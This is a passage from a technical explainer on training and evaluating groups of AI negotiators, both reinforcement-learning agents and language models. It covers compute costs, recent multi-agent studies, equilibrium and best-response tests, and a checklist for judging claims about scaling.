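| 5 | 27 (702) | A new policy for one agent of each type in turn | The other 26 agents | The new policy gains less than 2% |

The stage 2 test tracks offers because agents can cycle through strategies while the reward curve stays flat. Stage 5 is a best-response test, and a version that uses little compute is also worth running at the end of stages 2 and 3.

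Most of the computation comes in the last stage. Suppose stages 1 and 2 take 100,000 episodes each, stages 3 and 4 take 50,000 each, and an episode has ten rounds. The first two stages would then produce 12 million offers in total, the third 36 million and the fourth 351 million. Training all 27 agents for the same 300,000 episodes would produce about 2.1 billion, over five times as many. Since the first two stages, which have three agents each, account for only 3% of the offers, it is practical to repeat them ten times, and they are the best stages in which to check whether runs end in different equilibria.

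If training settles with nine agents but not with 27, more episodes are unlikely to help. The trainer could return to the saved policies from stage 3 and try smaller steps, a larger entropy bonus or more frozen seats, changing one thing at a time. If none of these works, an intermediate stage with 18 agents would show whether the instability grows gradually or starts at a particular number of agents.

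## Training language models to negotiate in groups

The plan for 27 negotiators assumes small networks that choose from a fixed set of offers. A *language model* is a much larger network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no fixed list of offers and can combine a price with a reason, a question or a threat. The model is the policy, because at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. A message of 100 tokens is therefore a sequence of 100 choices.

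This flexibility takes a lot of computation. The shared policy described earlier has about 27,500 weights and produces all of an agent's offers in one pass. A language model typically has billions of weights and needs a pass for every token it generates. It also has to process the conversation so far, which gets longer with every round.

### What a conversation costs

Suppose n agents talk in pairs for r rounds, and in each round every agent sends every other agent a message of L tokens. Together they write

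$$W = r\,n(n-1)L$$

tokens. If each recipient reads each message only once, reading doubles the total.

But a language model doesn't remember a conversation from one run to the next, so the usual practice is to give it the record again each time. In round t, the record of one pair's talks contains 2(t − 1) earlier messages. Over r rounds, an agent reads r(r − 1)L tokens for each counterpart, and all the agents together read

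$$R_{\text{pair}} = n(n-1)\,r(r-1)L$$

A negotiator with a limited budget also needs to know how its other talks are going. If it rereads all n − 1 of its conversations before writing each message, the total is n − 1 times as high:

$$R_{\text{own}} = n(n-1)^2\,r(r-1)L$$

The table adds reading and writing together for ten rounds of 100-token messages.

| What each agent reads | Tokens, n = 2 | Tokens, n = 27 |
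|---|---|---|
| Each incoming message once | 4,000 | 1.4 million |
| Its talks with one counterpart, before each message to it | 20,000 | 7 million |
| All its own talks, before each message | 20,000 | 165 million |
| Everyone's talks, before each message | 20,000 | 2.2 billion |

Going from two agents to 27 multiplies the values in the first two rows by 351 and those in the third by about 8,250. Doubling the number of negotiation rounds also roughly quadruples the amount of rereading.

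These figures are for one episode. If training took 10,000 episodes and each agent reread all its own talks, the models would process about 1.6 trillion tokens. For comparison, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes pre-training its base model on 15 trillion tokens of text.

Several methods reduce the computation. Software can store the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read, which avoids most of the repeated work but uses memory for every open conversation. An agent can read its record once per round and write all 26 messages in a single run, which brings the 165 million tokens back down to 7 million. It can also read only the most recent messages, but it may then forget an earlier promise.

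Training a separate policy for each agent takes more memory with language models than it did with small networks. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 27 separate copies would need 1.6 terabytes, before counting the extra memory for training. Keeping one copy of the model fixed and training a small set of additional weights for each agent requires less memory.

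### Choosing which buyer to talk to

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a language model to negotiate with three buyers, each in a private channel, and sell one product to one of them. Of the four agents, only the seller was learning. The buyers were frozen copies of a 30-billion-parameter model already trained to bargain one-on-one, and the seller started from the same model without that training.

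The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide how to divide them among the buyers. On each turn it wrote a private note, chose a buyer, wrote a message and gave a formal action, such as a price or an acceptance. Because the action was separate from the message, the software could calculate the reward without interpreting the text.

One buyer could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%, but the seller wasn't told which was which. All three opened with 25–30% of the list price, so their first offers revealed little about how much they could pay. The seller's reward was the share of the gap between cost and list price that it captured, capped at 1. The reward was zero if there was no deal and −1 if the seller broke a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost.

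In one test, the product was a stroller caddy that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Before training, the seller talked to only one of the three buyers and accepted $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. After training, it quoted the list price to all three, then concentrated on the one that raised its offer and sold the caddy for $32.50, for a reward of 0.85.

The seller learned in stages. In the first 12 updates, it almost stopped offering to sell below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of episodes. By update 30, it was closing more deals, but it contacted fewer buyers and sold at prices close to cost. It learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price only after that. Training ended after 72 updates.

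Liu and colleagues then tested the seller on 128 new products. They also ran a harder test with five buyers, nine messages, more varied budgets and no restriction on opening offers.

| Seller | Reward, three buyers | Share of deals with the richest buyer | Reward, five buyers | Share of deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.58 | 99.5% | 0.54 | 70.7% |
| Same model before training | −0.15 | 57.1% | 0.06 | 56.4% |
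| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 0.12 | 38.2% | 0.40 | 46.5% |

In the first test, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, contacted nearly all three buyers on average but usually sold to one of the two poorer buyers. It did much better in the second test, partly because the richest buyer now made the highest opening offer 64% of the time.

The five-buyer test is limited evidence of general skill because all the buyers came from three stages of the same training run. The seller never faced a person or a different kind of model. The seller also had only one item to sell, so it never had to combine several deals, as Bob does with his chips.

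### Turning a conversation into a reward

In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), a model learns by discussing dilemmas with a frozen copy of itself, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The two take opposing viewpoints. The copy stays fixed during each conversation but receives the learner's latest weights after each update. This is closer to self-play than to training against a permanent opponent, and the learner still has to adapt to a changing partner.

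The agents have at most seven turns to agree. To save memory, each reads only the two most recent turns before writing. Training a 14-billion-parameter model this way took about 110 hours on one graphics card. The training kept most of the model's weights fixed and updated a small additional set.

A second language model judges whether the agents have agreed and scores the result from 0 to 5, with zero for no agreement. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't use a critic. It runs eight conversations about the same dilemma and compares each score with the group's average:

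$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If seven conversations score 4 and the eighth ends without agreement and scores 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32. Each successful conversation gets an advantage of +0.38, and the failed one gets −2.65. Every token the learner wrote in a conversation gets the same advantage, so a good argument in a failed conversation also becomes less likely. This problem would be much worse with 26 simultaneous conversations scored together by their total profit.

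During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. When another model compared final proposals, it preferred the trained model's to the original's 57–63% of the time, depending on the method used to select words. However, Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out that faster agreement could mean premature compromise. The agents also weren't competing for profit, because the score rewards a solution that serves a common ideal. The method would need a different reward to teach a seller to hold out for a better price.

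*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) addresses the problem of giving every agent the same credit. Its method, SHARP, trains a planner, which divides a question into parts, and one or more workers, which search for the answers. All of them learn, but they share one network of 8 billion parameters and differ only in their instructions. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, its own contribution and a small bonus for using tools correctly.

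To measure a worker's contribution, SHARP hides that worker's output and checks whether the team still gets the right answer. The worker's credit is 1 if the answer changes from right to wrong and −1 if it changes from wrong to right. The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but because it removes only one worker at a time, it is closer to a difference reward. The approximation fails when workers duplicate each other's work. If two workers both find the answer, hiding either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, whereas exact Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

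SHARP averaged 32.6 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave all agents the same reward. On the one set it trained for, it scored 50.8% against 47.0%, or about eight more correct answers on a 200-question test. Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. Even after training, only 13% of the workers' contributions improved the result and 4% made it worse, so most made no difference.

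Hiding a conversation after the fact would be less reliable in bargaining, because a buyer who hadn't received an early offer might have behaved differently from then on.

### Hundreds of agents, but at most one learner

Much larger groups of language models have traded without being trained on the results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customers search for a restaurant or contractor, ask about prices and services, receive proposals and pay for the one they choose.

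Customers in this market also contact only businesses that appear in their search results, and most models contacted just a few of those. This is far less negotiation than if every agent made an offer to every other agent, which would produce 159,600 offers per round among 400 agents.

When each customer received the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary search results, customers' total gain fell as the list grew from three businesses to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a market can run with hundreds of agents and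 still work badly.

Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm trains only one agent, a coordinator that divides a task into parts, creates helper agents and combines their results. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the version based on Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 helpers. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* puts the limit at 300 for the next version, K2.6, and reports that the system now runs on Kimi K3. Zhang warns that such figures are companies' claims about what their products can do and don't document how training worked. The number of agents in each training episode may therefore have been different.

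The helpers are fixed versions of the model, and only the coordinator's weights change. Freezing the helpers avoids non-stationarity and makes credit easier to assign. The team's answer is an unreliable measure of each helper's work, because a team can be right despite a helper's mistake or wrong even when most helpers did well. With the helpers frozen, training only has to judge how the coordinator used them. The Kimi Team began with small helper models and later switched to larger ones. This changed the coordinator's environment, but only when the trainers chose.

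A coordinator trained only on final results may do all the work itself or create helpers it doesn't need. The reward therefore includes a bonus for using helpers and another for subtasks they complete, both of which shrink to zero during training. *Kimi K2.5* also measures time in *critical steps*, which count the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest helper in each group. If the coordinator takes one step to start three helpers that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, that counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 34 in total. Splitting the longest job into two equal halves would reduce the count to 11, while adding a helper for one of the shorter jobs would not change it.

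In broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. But more helpers don't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the coordinator and treats its helpers as part of the environment.

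In all of this work, the helpers cooperate. They have no profits of their own and no reason to hold out for a better deal, so a swarm of 300 helpers is not evidence that 300 rivals can learn to bargain.

| System | Agents | Agents learning | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 in training, 6 in the harder test | 1 | Selling to one of several buyers |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | 2 | 1, with its partner updated to match | Agreeing on a dilemma |
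| SHARP | A planner and one or more workers | All, with one shared network | Answering questions as a team |
| Bansal and colleagues | 400 | None | Buying and selling |
| Agent Swarm (K2.5) | A coordinator and up to 100 helpers | 1 | Completing a task as a team |

A single negotiator could still use the swarm's design, with a frozen helper for each of its 26 counterparts and a coordinator trained to set price limits and divide the budget among the helpers. Each helper would read only its own conversation and send the coordinator a short summary. This would avoid most of the rereading that makes all-pairs talk so compute-intensive, but it is untested in negotiation.

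### Does a capable model still need joint training?

A pre-trained model can skip much of the early trial and error. The two copies in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' study reached agreement about 91% of the time before the study trained them, whereas the laptop buyer that learned from scratch was still overpaying at the end of its training. The first stage of the plan for 27 negotiators might therefore be much shorter with language models.

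But general skill doesn't guarantee good bargaining. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models from several developers as sellers, without applying their own training. Eight had a negative average reward, including one with a trillion parameters, so size alone wasn't enough.

Liu and colleagues trained one seller against frozen buyers, which in effect tested whether the original model was already playing its best response. The seller's average reward rose by 0.73, on a scale where 1 means selling at the list price, so the original seller was far from its best response and the agents were not near an equilibrium. The buyers would then have a reason to change too. A buyer that learned to expect a firm seller might stop raising its offers so quickly, and the seller would have to adapt again. Liu and colleagues leave open whether training both sides would lead to a stable result or to endless cycles.

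Using many copies of one model adds a further risk, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a seller invents a false deadline, and each of 26 buyers has a 10% chance of believing it. The chance that more than half believe it is about 1 in 33 million if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are copies that all react the same way. The actual risk is likely somewhere in between, since copies see different conversations and choose their words partly at random.

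Mixing models from different developers should help with mistakes specific to one model, but many models share some biases. Every model in Bansal and colleagues' market favoured the first proposal, and most of the untrained sellers in Liu and colleagues' test sold to the richest buyer in less than half their deals. Liu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable makes them too willing to settle.

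Joint training could correct such habits, but it could also make them permanent. If customers always accept the first proposal, businesses learn to respond quickly instead of lowering their prices. A customer that then tries waiting finds no better offer, so it does not learn to wait. A trainer could make waiting worthwhile by including some businesses that respond slowly but charge less.

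## Checking whether a result at dozens of agents holds up

Suppose a paper reports that 27 agents have learned to negotiate. A reader who wants to rely on this result can start with questions that require no computation. Later tests can require more computation than the training did.

### Count the learners

A simulation often has far more agents than trained policies. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simulates an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government, but trains only three policies, one for each kind of agent. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 1,000 agents to guess a hidden yes-or-no answer while also agreeing with their neighbours. All 1,000 share one network that takes each agent's identity as an input, and a million training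 steps took 35 minutes on one graphics card.

| | Agents | Agents that learned | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop market (Bagga and colleagues) | 8 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate game (Moll-Elsborg and colleagues) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RICE-N | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Economy with consumers and firms | 111 | 111 | 3 |
| Guessing game (Seier and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If 27 negotiators share a policy, a good result shows that one policy can play all 27 roles, but not that 27 rival firms could each train their own negotiator and reach a stable outcome. The agents may even all behave the same way. A trainer can check this in seconds by giving the network the same observation with each of the 27 identity inputs and comparing the offers.

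### Compare population sizes fairly

A claim that a method scales rests on comparing results at different population sizes, and the outcome depends on what is held constant. Suppose three negotiators, each with its own network, trained for 300,000 episodes of ten rounds. An experimenter could choose a matching training budget for 27 negotiators in at least three ways.

| What stays the same | Episodes with 27 agents | What the comparison tests |
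|---|---|---|
| Episodes per agent | 300,000 | Whether the method works when each agent trains for as long |
| Episodes per agent, added up over all agents | 33,333 | Whether it works with the same total experience |
| Total number of offers | 2,564 | What the same amount of computation buys |

A run of 2,564 episodes could fail because it was too short. If agents of the same type share a policy, each policy learns from nine agents instead of one, so it gets more training data than a separate policy would in the same number of episodes.

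Settings can also change how methods rank. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards on one task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth method. A trainer should therefore tune every method equally carefully at each number of agents. The methods should also get the same help, since SALT's large advantage over MAPPO came partly from an exact algorithm for assigning targets.

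Adding agents can change the task. In the earlier example, a second seller pushed the price of a machine from 70 towards 55. The first seller would earn less because of the competition, even if it had learned just as well. To keep the level of competition constant, a trainer can fix the ratio of buyers to sellers and the stock per buyer. In all-pairs negotiation, each agent still has more counterparts as n grows, so it helps to run a second version that fixes the number of counterparts per agent, for example at four, for every size.

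The problem is clearest with simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusing to Coordinate* that adding agents changes the robot's body and movement so much that comparing scores becomes meaningless. A partial solution is to divide the same body among different numbers of agents. Their tests include a six-jointed robot controlled by either two agents or six. An existing method, HATD3, scored 8,733 with two agents and 8,454 with six, only 3% lower. The paper's own method, OMAD, fell from 14,369 to 11,044, but it trained for three million steps with two agents and only one million with six, so the drop may have little to do with the number of agents.

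Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Flowing Faster to Coordinate*. They instead vary the number of agents in Cooperative Navigation, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding. The table shows three of the six methods they compared, including their own, OMAF. Higher scores are better.

| Method | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAF | −429 ± 8 | −1,433 ± 15 |
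| OMAD | −445 ± 3 | −1,801 ± 37 |
| HATD3 | −464 ± 17 | −1,445 ± 41 |

OMAD came second with 10 agents and last with 20, so a ranking at one size may not hold at another. With 20 agents, OMAF leads HATD3 by 12 points, which is less than the spread between runs of either method. The lower scores with 20 agents are not enough to conclude that coordination got worse, because there are also more landmarks to cover and 190 pairs of agents that could collide, up from 45.

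The second paper's two columns may also reflect different amounts of training. The 10-agent scores for OMAD and HATD3 are identical in the two papers, although the first describes five runs per method and the second describes three, so the second paper may have reused the earlier scores.

### How large the common benchmarks are

Geng and colleagues list the team sizes in the experiments they reviewed.

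| Benchmark | Agents |
|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (SMAC) | 2 to 27 |
| Newer StarCraft battles (SMACv2) | 5 to 20 |
| Google Research Football | 2 to 11 |
| Particle tasks, such as Cooperative Navigation | 2 to 11 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 2 to 3 |
| Traffic signals (SUMO) | 2 to 100 |
| Traffic signals (CityFlow) | 16 to 2,510 |

SMAC, one of the most popular benchmarks, goes up to 27 agents. The survey finds that few benchmarks are designed for scaling, and that researchers using the same benchmark often choose different scenarios or measures. None of the benchmarks in the table involves bargaining over a price. Success in a StarCraft battle with 27 units is evidence about teammates rather than rival negotiators, and controlling thousands of traffic signals is no more similar to negotiation.

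### Repeat the run

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently because they start from different random numbers. *CRAX* reports 20 runs of every method on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. It shrank to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five, and more runs narrowed it little further. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few happened to have similar scores.

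Rawat cites a study of Atari games in which comparing scores from five runs per task made a useless change look beneficial about half the time. That study recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can hide an equilibrium that only a few runs reach. If sellers take nearly all the gains in two of ten runs, the interquartile mean of their profit leaves out both, so for negotiators it is better to show every run.

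Ten runs are a reasonable minimum. If one run in five ends in a particular outcome, three runs have a 51% chance of missing it, ten have an 11% chance and 20 have a 1% chance.

### When runs differ, find out why

The climate game of Moll-Elsborg and colleagues shows how hard a spread can be to interpret. It has four identical countries, each episode covers 70 years, and each setting was run three times. These are the results with the medium penalty for breaking a deal.

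| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Collective reward | −85.57 to −85.25 |
| Peak warming (°C) | 1.467 to 1.473 |
| One country's share of the total effort | 18% to 30% |
| Average effort in accepted deals, from 0 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| Accepted proposals per country | 3 to 138 |

The number of accepted proposals also varied widely with the low penalty (21 to 121) and the high one (0 to 117).

Failed training probably doesn't explain the medium-penalty results. All three runs did better than equal effort, with almost the same reward and warming, and the countries kept every commitment. The runs may have reached different equilibria, some with many deals and some with few. The number of deals may also hardly matter, because only a country's most demanding deal binds it, and a promise of zero effort requires nothing.

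The range also mixes two kinds of difference. It covers four countries in three runs, so 3 and 138 could come from two countries in the same run. A trainer with the saved policies could investigate as follows:

1. List the four countries' results separately for each run, sorted from most deals to fewest. Since the countries are identical, runs that match after sorting may have the same equilibrium with the roles swapped.
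2. Train each run for longer and track its proposals in fixed test situations. If they keep changing, the run has not settled.
3. Remove the deals that don't bind anyone and see whether behaviour or rewards change. If neither does, the number of deals was unimportant.
4. Run a best-response test in each run. If no country can gain much but the runs still differ, they have probably reached different approximate equilibria. Large gains mean that the policies are not near an equilibrium, even if they have stopped changing.

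### Run a best-response test

For the 27 negotiators, the full test works like this:

1. Freeze all 27 policies and measure agent 5's average profit.
2. Replace agent 5's policy with one that can learn, and keep the other 26 frozen. Start one search from a copy of the old policy and another from random weights.
3. Train until profit stops rising.
4. Compare the best new policy with the old one in fresh episodes.
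5. Repeat for the other agents and report the largest gain as well as the average.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that a small network is enough for the learner when the other agents are frozen. The study trained a separate learner for each position at the table, in case some positions were easier to exploit.

The final comparison needs enough episodes to detect a small gain. With 26 unrelated deals whose profits each have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a gain of 10 takes 832 episodes with each policy, by the formula given earlier.

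*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) warns that a small average gain does not rule out a large gain for one agent. If one of 27 equally profitable negotiators could gain 27% and the others nothing, the average would be only 1%. Testing only a few agents can also miss large gains. Seier and colleagues tested three randomly chosen agents and found gains of up to 20%. If three of the 27 negotiators could gain a lot, a random sample of three would miss all of them 69% of the time.

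### What the test costs

Suppose each search takes 50,000 episodes. The frozen agents still have to make their offers, so one search produces 351 million offers, as many as the last training stage in the earlier plan. Testing 27 different agents takes 9.5 billion offers, about 24 times as many as the plan's whole training. If the agents belong to three types, testing one of each takes 1.05 billion offers, 2.6 times as many as the whole training. Testing one agent per type is enough only if agents of the same type are interchangeable, so a seller with an unusually large stock needs its own test.

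Another shortcut is to retrain all agents of one type together. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that retraining gained consumers less than 3%, firms less than 10% and the government less than 1% of the reward improvement they had made during the original training. The other tests changed the policies of 100 consumers or 10 firms at once, so only the government's figure shows the gain from a single agent changing its policy.

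The two tests can produce opposite results. In the buyers' cartel described earlier, any one buyer could raise its profit from 600 to 800 by buying more. If the buyers share a policy and retrain together, they all buy more, the price rises and each earns only 450. The group test would then show a loss of 150, although a single buyer could have gained 200. Something similar may have happened in the simulated economy, where retraining sometimes lowered the consumers' average reward.

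### Why a weak search understates the gain

A best-response search may miss the best policy, so the gain it finds is only a lower bound. A gain of zero could mean either that the agents are at an equilibrium or that the search was poor. *NashPG* (2025) avoids this problem in small poker games by calculating the exact best response from every possible situation. For larger games, it trains a new PPO opponent to approximate the best response, and 27 negotiators would need a similar approximation.

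A trainer can check the search by running it on policies from the middle of training, when it should still find gains. In the simulated economy, the search found large gains at that point and much smaller ones at the end of training. Using several learning methods and keeping the largest gain also helps. Li and colleagues, who developed the planner for 10,000 agents, used three methods.

Training a new agent against fixed policies gives stronger evidence when the agent finds a way to gain than when it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player game in which a PPO opponent learned to win more than half its games against the policies from every method tested, including policies trained in a league. This was enough to show that none of the policies was close to a Nash equilibrium.

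### A cheaper test with fixed changes

Comparing fixed policies needs no training. At three levels of climate damage, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues compared equal effort with the case described earlier, in which one country does less.

| Climate damage | Each country under equal effort | The country that cuts its effort | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −12.40 | −12.27 | −12.45 |
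| Medium | −21.78 | −21.69 | −21.87 |
| High | −47.71 | −47.42 | −48.12 |

At every damage level, an agent gains by doing less than an equal share, so equal effort is not an equilibrium without penalties. The learned policies did worse than equal effort at all three levels, by 8% to 10% when damage was high. This comparison doesn't show whether the learned policies are an equilibrium.

A trainer can test a result by making simple changes to one trained agent and leaving the rest alone. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) does this in two-player games, trying a list of alternative behaviours for one agent and keeping the one that benefits that agent most. It also records how the change affects the other player.

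For a negotiator, the list could include asking for 10% more, refusing to concede until the last round, or rejecting every offer from one counterpart. Testing five changes for one agent of each type takes about 15,000 episodes, a tenth as many as three full searches. If any change is clearly profitable, the agents are not in equilibrium, and the trainer can skip the full searches. Otherwise, the full searches are still necessary.

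### Change the partners and the population

In Seier and colleagues' guessing game, agents could earn the reward for agreement by all opening with the same guess. To keep them from relying on this arbitrary habit, the researchers randomly swapped the labels of the two answers for some agents at the start of each episode, in both training and evaluation, so a fixed opening guess no longer worked. A similar test for negotiators is to shuffle the identity numbers of agents of the same type. If deals collapse, the agents may have learned a rule such as "sell to agent 7".

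A trainer with ten finished runs can also move one agent of each type from each run into another run, then compare each moved agent's profit with that of the agent it replaced. At 1,000 episodes per test, this takes 30,000 episodes and no training. Tests against scripted agents and agents from other developers are stricter, and the Supply Chain Management League is designed to provide them.

Testing the same policies with 26 or 28 agents shows whether they depend on having exactly 27. Removing one ordinary agent should change little, but removing the only seller of a part may change a lot. With 54 agents, the equilibrium itself may be different, so the policies should be compared with ones trained at that size.

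### Measure who gets the gains

If 18 of the 27 negotiators earn 120 each and nine earn nothing, the average profit is 80, the same as if everyone earned 80. The average therefore can't show that a third of the agents are shut out. Three other measures are more informative:

- *Deals reached*, as a share of the deals that could benefit both sides. This can't stand alone, because an agent can close deals by overpaying, as the laptop buyer did.
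- *Joint gains*, as a share of the most that all the agents could earn together. In a simulator, the trainer knows everyone's private values and can often calculate or estimate this maximum.
- *Division*, including the lowest profit, the profit of each type and the number of agents that end up below their reservation value.

The climate game shows why it matters how the total is divided, even when the total improves. With the medium penalty, the countries' combined score was better than under equal effort in all three runs, but at least one country scored −21.92, worse than the −21.78 it would have scored under equal effort.

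### A short checklist

The costs below are for 27 negotiators of three types.

| Check | Reason for doubt | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| How many policies learned? | Most agents are scripts or copies | None |
| Was the comparison between sizes fair? | Budget, tuning or crowding changed without explanation | Separate tuning and runs at each size |
| How much do runs differ? | The paper gives only an average, or has fewer than ten runs | Nine more training runs |
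| Have the policies settled? | Offers keep changing while rewards stay flat | Some further training |
| Does a simple change pay? | One agent gains by asking for more | 15,000 episodes |
| Does a trained best response pay? | The gain is large, or nobody tested the search | 150,000 episodes or more |
| Do the policies work with strangers? | Deals collapse with new partners or shuffled identities | 30,000 episodes |
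| Who gets the gains? | Some agents earn little or nothing | Almost none |
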